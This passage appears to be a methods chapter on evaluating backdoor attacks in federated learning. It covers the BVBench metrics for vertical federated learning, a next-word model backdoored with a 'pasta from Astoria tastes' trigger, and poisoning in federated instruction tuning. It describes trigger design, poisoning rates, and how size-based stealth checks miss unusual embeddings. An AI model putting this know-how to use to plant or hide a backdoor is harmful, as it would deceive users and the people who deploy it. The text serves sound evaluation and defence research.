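Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark, BVBench, with nine attacks, eight defences and five datasets whose features divide naturally among parties. Many of these datasets have one very common class, so the benchmark replaces ordinary accuracy with macro-F1. It also averages attack success over the classes:

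attack success = (1/C) Σ_c (share of triggered inputs from class c that the model labels t)

Here C is the number of classes and t is the target label. Each class counts equally, so an attack cannot score well just by converting the most common one.

Unlike the standard definition, this sum includes class t itself. The published results are also averages over all possible targets, so an attack with no effect does not score zero. If the choice of target does not affect the predictions, each triggered input gets the same label for every target, so it counts as a success for exactly one of the C targets and the average is 1/C. The average can be lower if the triggers push predictions away from their targets. The table compares 1/C with the results for two attacks.

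| Dataset | Classes | 1/C | BAEVFL | BackSplitVFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificially divided | 10 | 10.0% | 68.1% | 88.0% |
| Satellite images | 4 | 25.0% | 27.5% | 100.0% |
| KUHAR, human activity | 18 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 72.1% |
| PTB-XL, heart recordings | 5 | 20.0% | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Vehicle | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 87.6% |
| NUSWIDE | 2 | 50.0% | 70.0% | 82.0% |

BAEVFL's success rates on Vehicle and KUHAR both equal 1/C, so on average the attacker had no control over the label in either case, even though the rate on Vehicle is six times as high. Its 70.0% success rate on NUSWIDE would be about 40% under the standard definition, if the model gave the target label to every triggered input that truly belonged to the target class.

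Defences need the same comparison. VFLIP, a defence that tries to detect and repair altered embeddings, reduced average attack success on NUSWIDE from 82.8% to 50.0%. Because 50.0% is exactly the value expected when the target has no influence, this result is consistent with stopping the attack completely rather than partly. However, the model's macro-F1 was 41.94% on both clean and triggered inputs. A model that always predicted one class would produce this pattern if that class made up about 72% of the test set, so VFLIP may have stopped the backdoor by ruining the classifier.

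Zhao and colleagues measure such damage with utility recovery, the macro-F1 on triggered inputs scored against their true labels. On Vehicle, a defence called VFLMonitor cut attack success from 73.7% to 29.0%. The insurer still usually got a wrong label for triggered inputs, with utility recovery at only 31.8%, compared with 62.5% on clean inputs.

### Stealth in the embeddings

The active party sees every embedding, so the benchmark measures stealth there. It takes the largest absolute value in an embedding, r, and finds the share F(r) of training embeddings with a smaller one. The stealth score is

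min( 1, 2(1 − F(r)) )

An embedding smaller than the median scores 1, and one larger than 99% of the training embeddings scores 0.02. An alarm threshold of 0.02 would therefore flag about 1% of clean inputs if they resembled the training data.

Zhao and colleagues then measured how well the score separates triggered from clean inputs, using AU-ROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AU-ROC was close to 1 for attacks with high success and between about 0.6 and 0.7 for attacks with success below 20%, so the attacks that worked were easy to detect. However, a low AU-ROC does not prove that an attack is hard to detect, because the score measures only size. An embedding with ordinary values in an unusual combination would look stealthy, but a more careful check might catch it.

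### The gap between research and practice

Papers on vertical federated learning often report attack success above 80% on CIFAR-10 images cut into parts. When Zhao and colleagues ran all nine attacks with the same networks and training settings, three stayed below 30% even on that dataset. On realistic data, some of the nine harmed the main task more than they affected triggered inputs. For example, VILLAIN cut macro-F1 on KUHAR from 62.9% to 12.4%, but its attack success rate was 0.04%.

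The attacks also need information a passive party would not normally have. All nine assume the attacker can identify some training examples of the target class or see the active party's predictions. A wearable maker might not even know what the insurer is predicting. One attack, LFBA, infers the labels it lacks, but on Vehicle its success fell by more than 25% when label quality fell by 20%. The defences designed for this setting have a similar problem, because all of them depend on embeddings known to be clean.

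Attack success varied with the target class and during training. On the satellite data, almost every attack worked best when the target was the most common class. In one run on Vehicle, BAEVFL's success rate fell from 100% to 0% within two passes over the data and returned to 100% two passes later, so testing only the final model could have given either result, depending on when training stopped.

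Zhao and colleagues reused each attack's CIFAR-10 settings on other datasets without retuning them, so a determined attacker might find better settings and exceed these results. But an attacker who cannot see the labels or the combined model would find tuning difficult.

### Perplexity and the next word

For a model that predicts the next word, accuracy is a crude measure, because several words can reasonably follow. Perplexity measures how much probability the model gives to the words that actually occur:

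perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p_i )

N is the number of words in the test text and p_i is the probability the model gave to word i. If three words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity would be 4, the same as if the model had chosen evenly among four words each time. Lower perplexity is better, so a harmful attack raises it. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary and test text.

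A backdoor can leave perplexity almost unchanged for the same reason it can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose the trigger phrase occurs once in a million words of ordinary text, and the backdoor cuts the probability of the correct next word after the trigger from 0.1 to 0.000001. A perplexity of 198.20 would rise by only about 0.002.

Dao and colleagues trained a small next-word model on Reddit posts, with each of 83,293 authors as a client and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. After 5,000 rounds without an attack, the model's perplexity was 198.20. To test the attack, they appended "pasta from Astoria tastes" to a text and counted a success if the model predicted "delicious". The backdoor's success rate was above 95% and fell by less than one point over the last 50 of the 200 honest rounds.

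Adding more test texts does little to make this result more certain. Every triggered text ends in the same four words, which probably dominate the prediction, so the model is likely to predict the target word for nearly all of them or nearly none. Testing several trigger sentences would be more informative than testing thousands of texts with one. For a keyboard that displays three suggestions, the evaluator should also count how often the target word is among the top three.

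Their second language task, Sentiment140, classifies tweets as positive or negative, so ordinary accuracy still works. The trigger is a fixed sentence at the start of the tweet, and the target is "positive". The clean model was 72.69% accurate. If its errors were split evenly between the two classes, it already labelled about 27% of negative tweets positive, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 70 points of a 95% success rate. The trigger sentence might shift predictions even without a backdoor, which only a test on the clean model can show.

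### Free-form answers and instruction tuning

A model that follows instructions has no single main task, so evaluators replace main-task accuracy with scores on several tasks, such as the share of exam questions answered correctly or ratings of written answers. They should report each task's score separately, since an average can hide a large loss on one of them.

Attack success needs a rule for deciding whether an answer shows the attacker's chosen behaviour. If the attacker wants a fixed phrase, a program can search for it. If the attacker wants a refusal or a biased recommendation, a person or another model has to judge, and the judge makes mistakes. Let d be the share of true successes that the judge recognises and e the share of other answers that it wrongly counts. Then

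true attack success = (measured rate − e) / (d − e)

With d at 90% and e at 5%, a measured rate of 22% means a true rate of 20%, and a measured rate of 5% means the attack never worked. The evaluator can estimate d and e by checking a sample of answers by hand.

Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If an attack succeeds on 10% of answers to a prompt, it succeeds at least once in ten independent tries 65% of the time. A paper therefore has to state how many answers it drew for each prompt and whether one success was enough to count the attack as successful.

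Federated instruction tuning trains a language model on examples held by many clients. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* raised the share of clients with poisoned data from 10% to 40%, with 10% of each such client's examples poisoned. The total share of poisoned examples therefore also grew, from 1% to 4% if all clients hold equally many. The sharp rise in attack success combines the effect of more poison with that of spreading it across more clients. An evaluator could separate these effects by comparing 40% of clients with a tenth of their examples poisoned against 10% of clients with four tenths poisoned, since the total amount of poison is the same in both cases.

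Dao and colleagues tested models that have fewer than 20 million parameters and only predict a word or a label. The persistence they found may not carry over to much larger models that write whole answers.

A text trigger can also consist of several phrases, each planted by a different client. The evaluator tests these phrases in the same way as the pieces of an image trigger, measuring attack success for all seven combinations if there are three phrases. The evaluator then repeats the test with the phrases in a different order and further apart. Lian and colleagues found that one piece often suffices, but they used image patches, so this needs checking for text.

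Part of a trigger matters more in text than in images, because people may type a single trigger phrase by accident. If one phrase occurs in 1% of ordinary prompts and produces the attacker's answer half the time on its own, the backdoor spoils 0.5% of ordinary answers. The ordinary test set should therefore include prompts that contain each phrase naturally.
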